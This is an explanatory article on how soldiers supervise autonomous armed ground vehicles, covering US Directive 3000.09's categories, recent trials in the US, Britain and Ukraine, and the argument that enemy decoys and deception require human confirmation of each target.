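# Human supervision of autonomous ground combat vehicles and the confirmation of targets under enemy deception

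## What does it mean for a soldier to be on the loop of a ground combat vehicle?

An uncrewed ground vehicle is a land vehicle with nobody aboard. A soldier can drive it by remote control, its own software can drive it, or the two can share the work. Armed versions existed by the 1930s, when the Soviet Union built the Teletank, a small tank with a machine gun. A crew in a second tank steered it by radio, and Soviet forces used it in the war with Finland in 1939. Software can now do parts of the crew's job, such as finding a way across country, searching for targets and turning the gun towards them, while a soldier supervises at a screen and has some control over whether the gun fires.

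People often describe a soldier who supervises an autonomous ground combat vehicle as being "on the loop". One of several reasons armies have for keeping a soldier in this role is that an enemy will put out decoys, or lead the machine to mistake civilians for soldiers, and a human check will catch the error. The strength of that argument depends on what the soldier can do in the seconds before a shot, and "on the loop" covers two quite different arrangements.

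### The vehicle and the operator's station

The drive consists of a chassis on tracks or wheels, an engine or battery, and a computer that steers. To steer by itself, the vehicle needs cameras, laser rangefinders, satellite positioning, and instruments that count wheel turns and measure tilt. The software uses these sensors to build a model of the ground nearby and pick a route from one waypoint to the next.

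Other cameras, usually including a thermal one, cover longer distances to find targets. Their images go to target-recognition software, typically a neural network trained on many labelled images. The software draws a box around part of the image and attaches a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.87". The score may differ from the actual probability that the object is a tank, and it doesn't indicate whose tank it is unless the designers also trained the network to distinguish that.

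The weapon station is a motorised mount for a machine gun, cannon or missile, with its own sight. It can turn towards an object the software has marked and stay aimed at it while the vehicle moves. The operator is the soldier who supervises one or more vehicles and can approve or stop an engagement. A radio link, or sometimes a fibre-optic cable, carries video to the operator and commands to the vehicle. The operator's station has a screen, a hand controller and a means of arming and firing the weapon. It may be in another armoured vehicle or in a cellar some kilometres away. The operator therefore sees the target mostly through the same sensors the software uses, unless a drone or another unit in the network is also looking at it.

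### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. Suppose the vehicle is watching a valley. It *searches* by sweeping its sensors across the ground. It *detects* something when a warm patch at the edge of a wood stands out from the background. It *classifies* the patch by assigning it to a broad class, such as a tracked vehicle rather than a cow or a sun-warmed rock. It is harder to *identify* the patch, because that means establishing what kind of tracked vehicle it is and which side it belongs to. A person or a machine then has to *decide* whether to attack. This step is called target confirmation when a person judges, before the weapon fires, that the object is what it seems and that the law permits an attack on it. After the weapon *fires*, the vehicle uses its sensors again to *assess* whether it hit the target and whether a second shot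 is needed.

An engagement can go badly wrong even when the early steps go right. Software that detects a farmer's crawler tractor and classifies it as a tracked vehicle has made no mistake so far. The tractor becomes an innocent target (a civilian, or anyone else protected from attack, whom the system takes for an enemy) only at identification. A good inflatable tank causes an error one step earlier, at classification, because it isn't a vehicle of any kind. It is a false target, an object with no military value that somebody has made to look real.

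The "loop" in "on the loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which military writers often call "observe, orient, decide, act". According to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, one way to measure a machine's autonomy is by how much it depends on people to complete that cycle.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and no one can step in.

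The US Department of Defense officially uses different vocabulary. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a policy dating from 2012, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an online journal of law and security, roughly matches the first two phrases to the Directive's categories. The match for the third phrase follows from the definitions.

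| Common phrase | Nearest category in Directive 3000.09 | The Directive's test |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | The weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
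| Human out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator |

Under the Directive, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. The operator must still choose which targets to engage.

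That choice can be coarser than "in the loop" suggests, because the Directive lets an operator select a group. A weapon can therefore be "semi-autonomous" without a person having confirmed every target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a general class of target, such as every tank of a given model, does not. An operator could select a column of six vehicles without looking closely enough to notice that five are tanks and the sixth is a bus. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the Directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

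The Directive also classifies operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, although the common phrases make them sound like an intermediate category. Under US policy, a vehicle that selects a target and fires unless someone stops it is an autonomous weapon, even if a soldier watches the screen the whole time. In most cases, such a vehicle needs an extra round of approval by senior officials.

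These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the Directive within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text was still the newest public version in early December.

### A veto and a permission

The categories differ in who selects the target. For a soldier at a screen, the difference is whether the gun fires if the soldier says nothing.

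In the strict sense, a soldier on the loop can veto an attack, but the vehicle will fire if the soldier does nothing. This differs from requiring the soldier to confirm the target, in which case the vehicle cannot fire until the soldier approves.

For example, an operator may be supervising a vehicle at the edge of a field when its software marks a tracked vehicle 900 metres away, labels it an enemy troop carrier and puts an alert on the screen. Fifteen seconds pass without the operator seeing the alert, because they are trying to free a second vehicle that has just slid into a ditch.

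If the operator holds a veto but is too busy to use it, the gun fires. If the target is a troop carrier, the machine has done its job without the operator's attention, which is much of the attraction of the design. If it is the farmer's tractor, the farmer is killed even though a soldier was formally supervising the weapon throughout. If the gun instead needs the operator's permission, it does not fire. The tractor drives on, but a real troop carrier would also drive on, or its crew would see the robot and shoot first.

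Suppose, as an invented example, that the software raises 100 alerts, 90 on enemy vehicles and 10 on false or innocent targets. The operator answers 70 in time and misses both kinds in the same proportion, so the 30 unanswered alerts contain 27 enemy vehicles and 3 mistakes. The vehicle fires at all 30 under the veto design and at none under the permission design. For the 70 answered alerts, the two designs give the same result if the operator judges equally well under both.

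In general, if *q* is the share of alerts that are mistaken and *a* is the chance that the operator answers in time, the veto design fires at *q*(1 − *a*) more wrong targets per alert than the permission design, and at (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) more right ones. Neither expression depends on the operator's skill. If the operator always answers, *a* is 1 and the choice of design makes no difference. Deception raises *q*. If decoys push the mistaken alerts from 10 in 100 to 50, the same 30 unanswered alerts include 15 enemy vehicles and 15 mistakes, and letting the gun fire without an answer looks much harder to justify.

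The assumption that the operator judges equally well under both designs is doubtful. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, can lead an operator to fail to object under a veto or to press "yes" out of habit under a permission. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation describing the latter problem at international talks on autonomous weapons. An operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. Requiring permission prevents the vehicle from firing when the operator doesn't respond, but it doesn't ensure that the operator has assessed the target before approving.

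A veto has to come in time. Under the Directive's definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to step in before damage becomes unacceptable. When a system fires many interceptors at a barrage of rockets, an operator who notices an error after the first launch can still prevent most of the harm. But when a vehicle aims its cannon at what may be a bus, the operator has to veto before the first round. The value of the veto therefore depends on how long the machine waits between marking the target and firing, and on whether the operator is looking.

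A broken radio link can also cause silence. If the vehicle needs permission to fire, an enemy who jams the link stops it from firing at anything new. If the operator has only a veto, jamming removes the only person who could have stopped a wrong shot, unless the designers have programmed the vehicle to treat a lost link as a "no". The version of the Directive that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 said that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The policy section of the 2023 text has no such clause, although a weapon that selected new targets itself after losing contact would hardly fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

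All of this is harder on land than in the air or at sea. An aircraft or ship usually stands out against a fairly plain background of sky or water. A ground vehicle has to pick its target out of trees, walls, wrecks and parked cars, often with half of the target hidden. A hedge or house may conceal an enemy until it is a few hundred metres away, leaving only seconds between detection and firing. Civilians live in the same places and use the same roads, and some fighters dress like them. Radio links are also less reliable, because a ground vehicle's antenna sits low and a hill or a row of buildings can block the signal. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the constant link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems in general, and lists electronic warfare, terrain and distance among the things that cut it. In the arithmetic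 above, *a* is likely to be low on land, and low in bursts, when the fighting is worst.

### One vehicle, several loops

A soldier may be in the loop for one of a vehicle's functions and on the loop for another. Firlej and Taeihagh split a weapon system into at least four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and point out that each can have its own level of autonomy. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun is nearly the reverse. It finds targets on its own with motion detectors, but its trigger and movement are not autonomous.

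An armed ground vehicle can combine modes in the same way. Its software keeps driving unless the operator, who watches the route, takes over to avoid a hazard such as a ditch. The software also searches for objects and marks them, and the operator can dismiss the marks that are plainly wrong. The operator is on the loop for both functions. For firing, the operator is in the loop, because the weapon stays locked until they approve the particular target. Firing requires approval because a mistake may kill someone, while mistakes in driving or searching usually do little harm even if the operator misses them.

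Many speakers have this mixture in mind when they say that a soldier is "on the loop", so the strict meaning would mislead their listeners. Just Security gives the example of the defence company Anduril, which has marketed its Altius aerial drones as having an operator on the loop. That would strictly mean that the drones attack unless somebody stops them. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which means the drone needs permission to attack.

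"In the loop" is also used loosely. A defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the Directive in 2022, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it contains no such rule. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon whose supervisor has only a veto, or even one with no supervisor, can in principle meet that standard.

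The hardware alone does not show which arrangement a vehicle has. According to Just Security, some weapons can run the whole engagement alone and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. With the same gun, sensors and software, a change of settings or orders could take an operator from having to approve fire to only being able to veto it. For approval purposes, the Directive treats a weapon that has both modes as autonomous. In the mixed arrangement, the soldier is "on the loop for driving and detection, in the loop for firing". That description is clumsy but accurate, and a listener can work out from it what happens when the operator is not watching.

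## How do armies divide decisions between the vehicle and the soldier today?

In nearly every case that armies have described publicly, a soldier decides whether an armed ground robot fires. Before that decision, some robots need a soldier to steer them constantly and look for targets on a screen, while on others, software drives, searches and alerts the soldier when it finds something. The table compares four cases: a US Army trial in 2020, a trial at Fort Knox in October 2026 by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a British exercise in Kenya, and the machine-gun robots that Ukraine uses against Russian troops.

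| Case | Who drives | Who detects | Who identifies | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, converted M113s, 2020 | A remote driver | The remote crew, through the robot's cameras | The remote crew | A remote gunner |
| DARPA, four-vehicle team, 2026 | Software | Software | Software flags a possible target and an operator judges it | An operator gives the order |
| British Army, robot scouts in Kenya, 2026 | Software or a remote operator | The robots, as forward scouts | People and software on the network, in unclear shares | Other weapons on the network |
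| Ukraine, machine-gun robots, 2026 | A remote operator | Operators, with help from aerial drones | Operators | A remote operator |

### From Future Combat Systems to the M113 trials

The US Army has wanted armed robots for more than twenty years. In the 2000s, its Future Combat Systems programme was meant to replace much of the armoured force with lighter vehicles, drones and robots on a shared network. The plans included two armed robots, one several times heavier than the other.

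Progress in driving had encouraged the planners. An earlier Army project, Demo III, had shown a vehicle driving itself across country, and NIST, the US standards institute, wrote that it was "now possible to envision the use of these vehicles in tactical situations". NIST added that engineers still had to develop the design methods, sensing and ways of representing knowledge that tactical behaviour would need. The robots never reached tactical use. The Army shelved the heavier one in 2007, the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009 over its cost and immature technology, and work on the lighter robot ended in 2011.

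The next attempt was more modest. Army engineers converted four M113s, tracked troop carriers of a 1960s design, into robots, and gutted two Bradley fighting vehicles to fit them with sensors and control stations. Jeff Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, described a first test to reporters in October 2019. According to Fox News, the robots scouted, called for artillery and, when people told them to, attacked and destroyed targets, while the soldiers stayed behind cover.

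Soldiers then worked with the four robots at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 15 June to 14 August 2020. QinetiQ's *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado Mountains* (2020) calls this the most complex experiment with heavy robotic vehicles up to then. Each robot had a driver and a gunner, who sat in one of the Bradleys and did the jobs of an ordinary armoured crew over a radio link. The four robots therefore needed eight soldiers, in addition to those who drove and commanded the Bradleys. This saved no labour, but it moved the crew out of the vehicle most likely to be hit first.

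It also depended heavily on the link, because a remote driver needs constant live video. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, told the same reporters that the network would be one of the greatest challenges, because a robot on the ground may "go behind a rock, down a hill, into a gully". A vehicle with self-driving software can cross the gully without a signal and report from the other side. Coffman also wanted the software so that soldiers could think about how to fight instead of how to control vehicles.

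Recognising targets was harder to automate than driving. In September 2020 the Army tried a smaller robot called Origin in Project Convergence, a series of experiments in connecting sensors to weapons. *Army robots hunt tanks in Project Convergence* (2020) reports that Origin's software recognised targets, and the robot then fired or called in artillery once a person had approved. According to the same article, recognition lagged because the software had to tell an American M1 Abrams tank from a Russian-made T-72, and a harmless Toyota pickup from one with a heavy machine gun in the back. It had to do this from ground level, against troops who know how to break up their outline with camouflage. Private companies had also spent a great deal on recognising faces in photographs and very little on this problem. Coffman called training algorithms to identify vehicles by type "a huge undertaking".

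Fox News had reported a year earlier that the technology to find, track and destroy a target without human intervention was "basically here". Both statements can be true. The sentry guns of the time suggest that a machine could complete the whole sequence in 2019, but doing so is much easier than identifying whose tank it is targeting.

### What became of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The M113s stood in for vehicles the Army planned to buy under its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme. Fox News described three sizes. The light robot would weigh under 10 tons, so a helicopter could carry it, and would have an anti-tank missile or a recoilless gun. The medium robot could weigh up to 20 tons and would add a cannon. The heavy robot had to be able to destroy tanks, and the Army did not consider it expendable. Coffman expected to choose among them by 2023.

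The Army narrowed the plan to a single light robot and in 2023 picked four companies to build prototypes. In 2025 it cancelled the programme, along with several other vehicle projects, before any fighting unit had received the robot as standard equipment. Price was part of the problem, because a robot that costs millions of dollars is a poor purchase if a drone that costs hundreds can destroy it.

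Parts of the work survived. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Army Special Operations Forces Train with Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that soldiers of the 1st Special Forces Group spent two weeks with Origin robots and fired machine guns and an automatic grenade launcher from them by day and night. One of DARPA's self-driving vehicles uses the chassis of the Ripsaw M5, which its manufacturer, Textron, had offered for the cancelled programme. In October 2025 engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, paired that vehicle with a rocket that pulls a line of explosive across a minefield to blast a lane through it.

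The Army still wants robots to meet the enemy before its soldiers do, its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper lists three divisions and an engineer brigade that are testing the idea. But many of the jobs involved don't require a gun, and some don't require anyone to identify a target. In August 2026, for example, the Army chose six companies to build robots that carry supplies forward, bring casualties back and extend the radio network, according to John (2026), in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*.

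### The Fort Knox trial

By 2026 the driving had improved a great deal. The four vehicles at Fort Knox came out of RACER, a DARPA programme that began in 2021 and produced software for driving off-road at speed. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes a package of algorithms, data and neural networks that users can install on any vehicle with suitable sensors. The software works without satellite positioning or a prepared map.

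RACER's main advance is handling ground it cannot see. A person driving over a hill doesn't brake at the crest, because roads rarely end there. RACER's software makes similar predictions from what its sensors have recorded so far and from earlier experience, and it slows down when the evidence is ambiguous. Engineers can also retrain it for a new landscape in about a day, while earlier systems took weeks.

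In November 2025 the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the Army's National Training Center in California, sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said a robot could now do work that would otherwise take human scouts 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. All of this concerns movement and observation. The Fort Knox trial added a weapon and a search for targets.

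The test took place on 15 October 2026 and began when an operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the robots to investigate. 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, calls this the first attempt to connect satellite imagery to a tactical ground operation.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test with four vehicles. One climbed a hill, scanning the terrain, while the other three waited. Halfway up, its software detected a possible target and the vehicle stopped abruptly. It carried a drone that the operator could use for a closer look or, with explosives on board, for an attack. Two of the waiting vehicles then drove forward to support it. The operator reviewed what the robots had found and ordered the shot, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (275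 metres) away.

DARPA describes the same division of labour in a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The vehicles "worked as a team" in searching the landscape, and a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement". Jason Gregory, a DARPA technical adviser at the trial, said the robots do all the moving and detecting themselves but do not fire until a person gives the order. Tom's Hardware says European allies asked for the trial, while Campbell and Slayton and the Taiwanese digest name US European Command, the American headquarters for forces in Europe. The Command wanted to know whether such vehicles could go ahead of its troops to find the enemy, and DARPA chose Fort Knox partly because the ground resembles Europe's.

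The lead vehicle at Fort Knox needed the operator's permission, not just the absence of a veto, so it would have kept waiting if the operator had not answered. Waiting is risky because a robot standing still on a hillside 275 metres from a real enemy is within easy range of a machine gun or a shoulder-fired rocket. Using the drone reduces the risk somewhat by giving a closer look without the vehicle driving closer, but it also takes time.

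The trial does not show how well the software finds targets. The published account describes one halt and one shot, on a range, after the operator had already learned from a satellite image roughly where to look. Estimating an error rate would require many runs with a mix of real targets, decoys and civilian vehicles. DARPA planned another test for December 2026, mainly to collect soldiers' opinions of the system, but no results had appeared by early that month.

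Since 2020, staffing has fallen from eight soldiers running four robots at Fort Carson to one operator supervising four at Fort Knox. A remote gunner at Fort Carson had watched the ground through the robot's sight for minutes before a target appeared, and so knew what the place looked like without one. The Fort Knox operator could leave that watching to software and look at the scene only after an alert. Automating the search therefore changed the firing decision, although a person still made it.

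### Scouts for other weapons

A ground robot can take part in an attack without carrying a weapon. In 2026 the British Army used two small tracked Gereon robots, from ARX Robotics, as forward scouts in Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. According to *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026), this was the first time ground robots had connected directly to the Army's digital targeting network, ASGARD. The network also linked to HX-2 drones, which fly to an area and can dive on a target there. Earlier that year, Gereon robots took part in the US Army's largest Project Convergence experiment so far, according to *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026).

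In this arrangement, the robot that detects the target and the drone that hits it are different machines, possibly kilometres apart and under different soldiers. Asking whether "the vehicle" has a human in the loop therefore misses much of what matters. One person may watch the robot's video, another may accept the target into the network, and a third may release the drone. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others has checked what the object is. On a Ukrainian robot or a converted M113, the soldier who fires has at least been looking through that machine's own camera.

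The US Army is planning for the same structure. *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a set of Army slides from February, gives aerial and ground robots the job of detecting and identifying targets and passing "target-quality data" to the artillery's command network for "immediate prosecution" by guns and attack drones. In the M113 trials six years earlier, a person identified the targets. The slides describe an aim, and a person may still have to approve each fire mission. But that person would receive a target that already has a label and a position, and would be under some pressure to decide quickly.

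According to Szondy's headline, the British targeting cycle runs ten times faster with the robots. The figure deserves caution until the Army or the Ministry of Defence provides timings to support it. It depends on whether timing starts when the target is first seen or first reported, and on which older method is used for comparison. The organisers of a planned exercise could choose both to make the improvement look larger.

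Even if the figure is right, people did not necessarily decide ten times faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old cycle took 50 minutes, with 3 spent on a person's judgement of the target and 47 on finding it, typing up reports, relaying them by radio and assigning a weapon. If a digital network cuts those 47 minutes to 2, the cycle takes 5 minutes, a tenfold gain, but the judgement still takes 3. Judgement now takes up 60 per cent of the cycle instead of 6, so anyone who wants another big gain in speed will look to shorten the time a soldier spends studying the picture.

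### Ukraine

Ukraine has far more combat experience with armed ground robots than the armies running these trials, and its robots are less automated than DARPA's. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) says most look like flatbed trolleys on tracks. They became common for carrying supplies to cut-off positions and bringing back the wounded. Ukraine now has several thousand of them, and during 2026 it increasingly used them to hold and retake ground.

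Noone recounts one such action north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and taken over a few small buildings. Remote operators attacked them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying large-calibre machine guns, and killed all five without any Ukrainian infantry taking part. The soldiers had expected any counterattack to begin with rifle fire from nearby troops. In July Ukraine also dropped a machine-gun robot, the ARK-1, onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast. The outcome of that raid is unclear.

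The drones and the robots make up for each other's weaknesses. A drone can look behind the walls and banks of earth that block the view from a camera on a low tracked vehicle. A ground robot carries a heavier gun and far more ammunition than a small drone, and it can stay in one place for much longer. The drone also gives the operator a view of the target that doesn't come from the robot's sensors. A painted plywood decoy that looks convincing from the front at ground level may look wrong from above.

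People drive the vehicles and fire their weapons by remote control. Starlink satellite terminals made this possible at scale because they hold a connection for much longer than ordinary radio, which is easy to jam. The terminals can do this partly because they switch frequencies quickly. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that the system is "not impervious" to jamming. Starlink blocked Russia's military use of the terminals in February 2026, and Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to disrupt the service for Ukraine. Relying on one company's satellites is a weakness even without jamming, and in October Defense One reported on the consequences of a Starlink outage in Ukraine.

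The obvious remedy is a robot that needs no link, and Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on one. Noone points out that aerial drones on both sides are moving towards full autonomy. Such drones commonly use software that keeps tracking a target the operator has picked and steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the video. Ground robots are harder to automate, because shellfire has churned up the land between the armies so badly that even machines with the latest vision software struggle to cross it. RACER's results in Texas and California are impressive, but the ground there had no such shell damage.

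Cost also matters, because a robot that drives itself needs more sensors and computing, and Ukraine expects to lose many of its robots. Croxton (2026) notes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys. If a robot survives only a few missions, keeping a soldier at the controls may be cheaper than fitting a computer that can replace the driver.

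### How far automation has gone

Software has taken over driving more completely than any other job, at least in trials. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* reports that soldiers of its 36th Engineer Brigade give self-driving vehicles a GPS location, and the vehicles work out their own routes. Some manufacturers automate only the driving. In 2024 the Estonian company Milrem sold Japan three of its THeMIS robots with a kit that follows waypoints on and off the road. Soldier Systems' *Milrem Robotics Awarded Contract to Deliver THeMIS UGVs to Japan* (2024) states that the kit is "used strictly for vehicle mobility". A buyer who wants software to look for targets has to add it separately.

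Detection is also shifting to the vehicle, with Fort Knox as the clearest example. The division between machine and soldier is least settled for identification. "Possible target" can mean anything from a warm shape on a hillside to a named model of enemy tank, and the more of this the software fills in before the operator looks, the less the operator judges independently.

Firing at people and crewed vehicles remains a human decision in all these cases. Defence against drones is the exception to watch. In August 2026, the U.S. Army tested a turret on a pickup truck that protected a group of mine-clearing robots at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* reports that the truck locked onto drones and shot them down "within seconds". That gives a soldier enough time to press a button but hardly enough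 to study a picture. The risk is easier to accept because a small drone has nobody aboard and a mistake usually destroys only a machine, although stray rounds could still hit someone when they fall.

Elsewhere, as with the weapons that Just Security described, the restraint comes more from policy than from engineering. An army could drop it quickly if it thought that waiting for the operator led to the loss of too many robots or let too many enemies escape.

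Human control over firing also has a gap that the table does not show. When software searches for targets, the operator decides only on what it flags. If the vehicle drives past an ambush because the software misses well-hidden enemy vehicles, the operator gets no alert and has nothing to decide. A remote gunner scanning the ground might have noticed the ambush.

Target confirmation became a separate step because of this automation. At Fort Knox, the software made the first judgement and the soldier made the second. The Ukrainian operator who finds a group of soldiers on a screen and shoots at them has no machine's proposal to confirm, so automation bias is unlikely to affect the decision. The operator can still make mistakes, including being fooled by a decoy.

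## Why would enemy deception require a human to confirm each target?

Nothing in the published accounts of the Fort Knox trial suggests that anyone tried to fool the robots, but in a war somebody would. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) gave an early version of the argument that this makes target confirmation necessary in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, which came out of a NATO group of seven countries working on uncrewed military vehicles. They considered well-organised fighters who mix with civilians, avoid recognisable military vehicles and use sophisticated deception. They concluded that a machine will have great trouble telling civilians from military targets when facing such an enemy, and that it takes experienced people to "see through and counter any new deception tactics". A human would therefore always have to make the final decision to engage.

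In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An enemy will study what the machine fires at.
2. The enemy can then present false targets, or make innocent people look like targets.
3. The machine cannot reason about why something looks as it does.
4. A human can.
5. An army should not attack innocent people, or waste its fire, when a check would prevent it.
6. So a human must confirm each target before the weapon fires.

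The first four steps are empirical, and evidence from a trial or a war could disprove any of them. The fifth is a claim about what an army ought to do, and people who make the argument rarely state it. It combines a moral reason with a prudential one, and the two reasons support different rules.

### The enemy, the machine and the human

An enemy can test an autonomous vehicle by standing a plywood tank on a hillside, watching whether the vehicle stops or shoots, then changing the paint and trying again. A trick that works on one vehicle will probably work on all those running the same software until engineers change it. Human gunners make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary more. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott and Stump (2019) expect adversaries to routinely feed misleading information to military machines. They cite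 experiments in which altered images fooled a trained network without the attacker having inside knowledge of it, so an enemy may not need to capture a vehicle before deceiving others like it.

The claim that the machine cannot reason about appearances has aged the most. It describes ordinary target-recognition software well, since such software has no way to work out why a tank would be sitting in an open field with no track marks behind it. Draper and colleagues used the term "brittleness" for a related weakness, in which rules fixed in advance fail in circumstances the designers did not foresee. By late 2026, though, large AI models can point out what looks staged in a photograph, so the claim is no longer true of computers in general, though it may still be true of the computer on the vehicle. Kott and Stump note that battlefield AI has to run on small processors with little electricity,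 and that enemy interference with the network will limit any help from bigger computers elsewhere. Only tests can show how well a model that fits on the vehicle resists deception.

Soldiers and engineers often take people's advantage over machines for granted. In *For Combat-Ready Robots, Add a Dash of Humanity*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, Vernon Lawhern of the Army Research Laboratory describes an experiment in which soldiers travelled through a simulated city wearing caps that recorded their brain waves. The soldiers looked for signs of danger, such as a man with a weapon or an overturned table that could hide a bomb, and for harmless things, such as a table they could see under. When a person notices something out of place, the brain produces a signal called the P300. The researchers wanted to know whether computer vision software could use this signal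 to pick out the same things a human would.

The design is based on the assumption that soldiers have an instinct worth copying. It did not include a test comparing soldiers with software in a scene that an enemy had arranged to fool both. Kott and Stump, at the same laboratory, are more cautious and write that humans and machines are both susceptible to deception. Whether people detect deception better than machines is a question for experiments, and the argument for human confirmation depends heavily on the answer.

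### Wasted shots and wronged people

A vehicle that fires at a decoy wastes ammunition and reveals its position with its muzzle flash, and an enemy missile crew waiting nearby may then destroy it. A commander can weigh these losses against the benefit of hitting a real tank. Let *p* be the chance that a tank-shaped object is a real tank, *V* the value of destroying a real one, and *W* the total loss from shooting at a fake, including the risk to the vehicle. On average, firing is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that *p* must be greater than *W*/(*V* + *W*).

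If a real tank is worth ten times as much as a wasted shot costs, firing is worthwhile when the chance that the target is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A commander with plenty of shells and cheap robots could then sensibly let the guns fire at anything that looks like a tank, even if most of the targets were plywood decoys. If a wasted shot costs half as much as a tank is worth, because missiles are scarce or firing usually gets the vehicle destroyed, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and a second look becomes much more attractive. The prudential case for confirmation therefore depends on these relative costs and can disappear when ammunition gets cheaper. It also depends on whether the benefit of preventing wasted shots outweighs the loss of real tanks that escape during the check.

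This calculation leaves out civilians, such as the driver of a bus mistaken for a target. A person who has done nothing to lose protection from attack has a claim not to be shot, and an army that shoots that person commits a wrong even if the shell was cheap and the battle goes well.

The enemy may even want the robot to kill an innocent person. A decoy can waste a shell and perhaps get a robot destroyed, but film of a foreign machine killing a family may be worth far more to the enemy. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, warned in an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility that a robot might be "tricked by the enemy into wrongful killing". Draper and colleagues quote a related point from a British air marshal, Sir Brian Burridge. He thought that winning a population's loyalty in war required an emotional connection with what was happening on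 the ground, and that robotic warfare drove commanders away from that connection.

An enemy can deceive targeting software without elaborate props. If the software treats a certain kind of pickup truck as hostile because fighters use it, fighters can confuse it by driving that truck through a village where everyone else drives one too. The same confusion can arise without intent to deceive. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of military ones.

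The moral case supports human confirmation wherever civilians may be present, whatever a shell costs. It is much weaker where civilians have certainly left, because mistakes there only waste ammunition. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is generally critical of autonomous weapons, accepts something close to this. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he endorses confining them to narrow settings where legitimate targets are much easier to tell from illegitimate ones, and thinks their use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. A rule that a human must confirm *each* target, everywhere, is stricter. One reason for the stricter rule is that an attacker can misjudge whether civilians have left, and an enemy who wants a massacre on film will try to cause that mistake.

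### Ruses, perfidy and doubt

Most battlefield deception is legal. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy or induce him to act recklessly without breaking the law of armed conflict or abusing his trust in its protections. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Inflatable decoy tanks are therefore lawful, and an army that deploys autonomous vehicles should expect to encounter them.

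The same article forbids perfidy, which means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, and then deliberately betraying that belief in order to kill, injure or capture him. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian can all qualify. The ban is practical as well as moral, because if soldiers who raise their hands keep pulling out grenades, the other side will stop accepting surrenders, and people who really want to give up will die.

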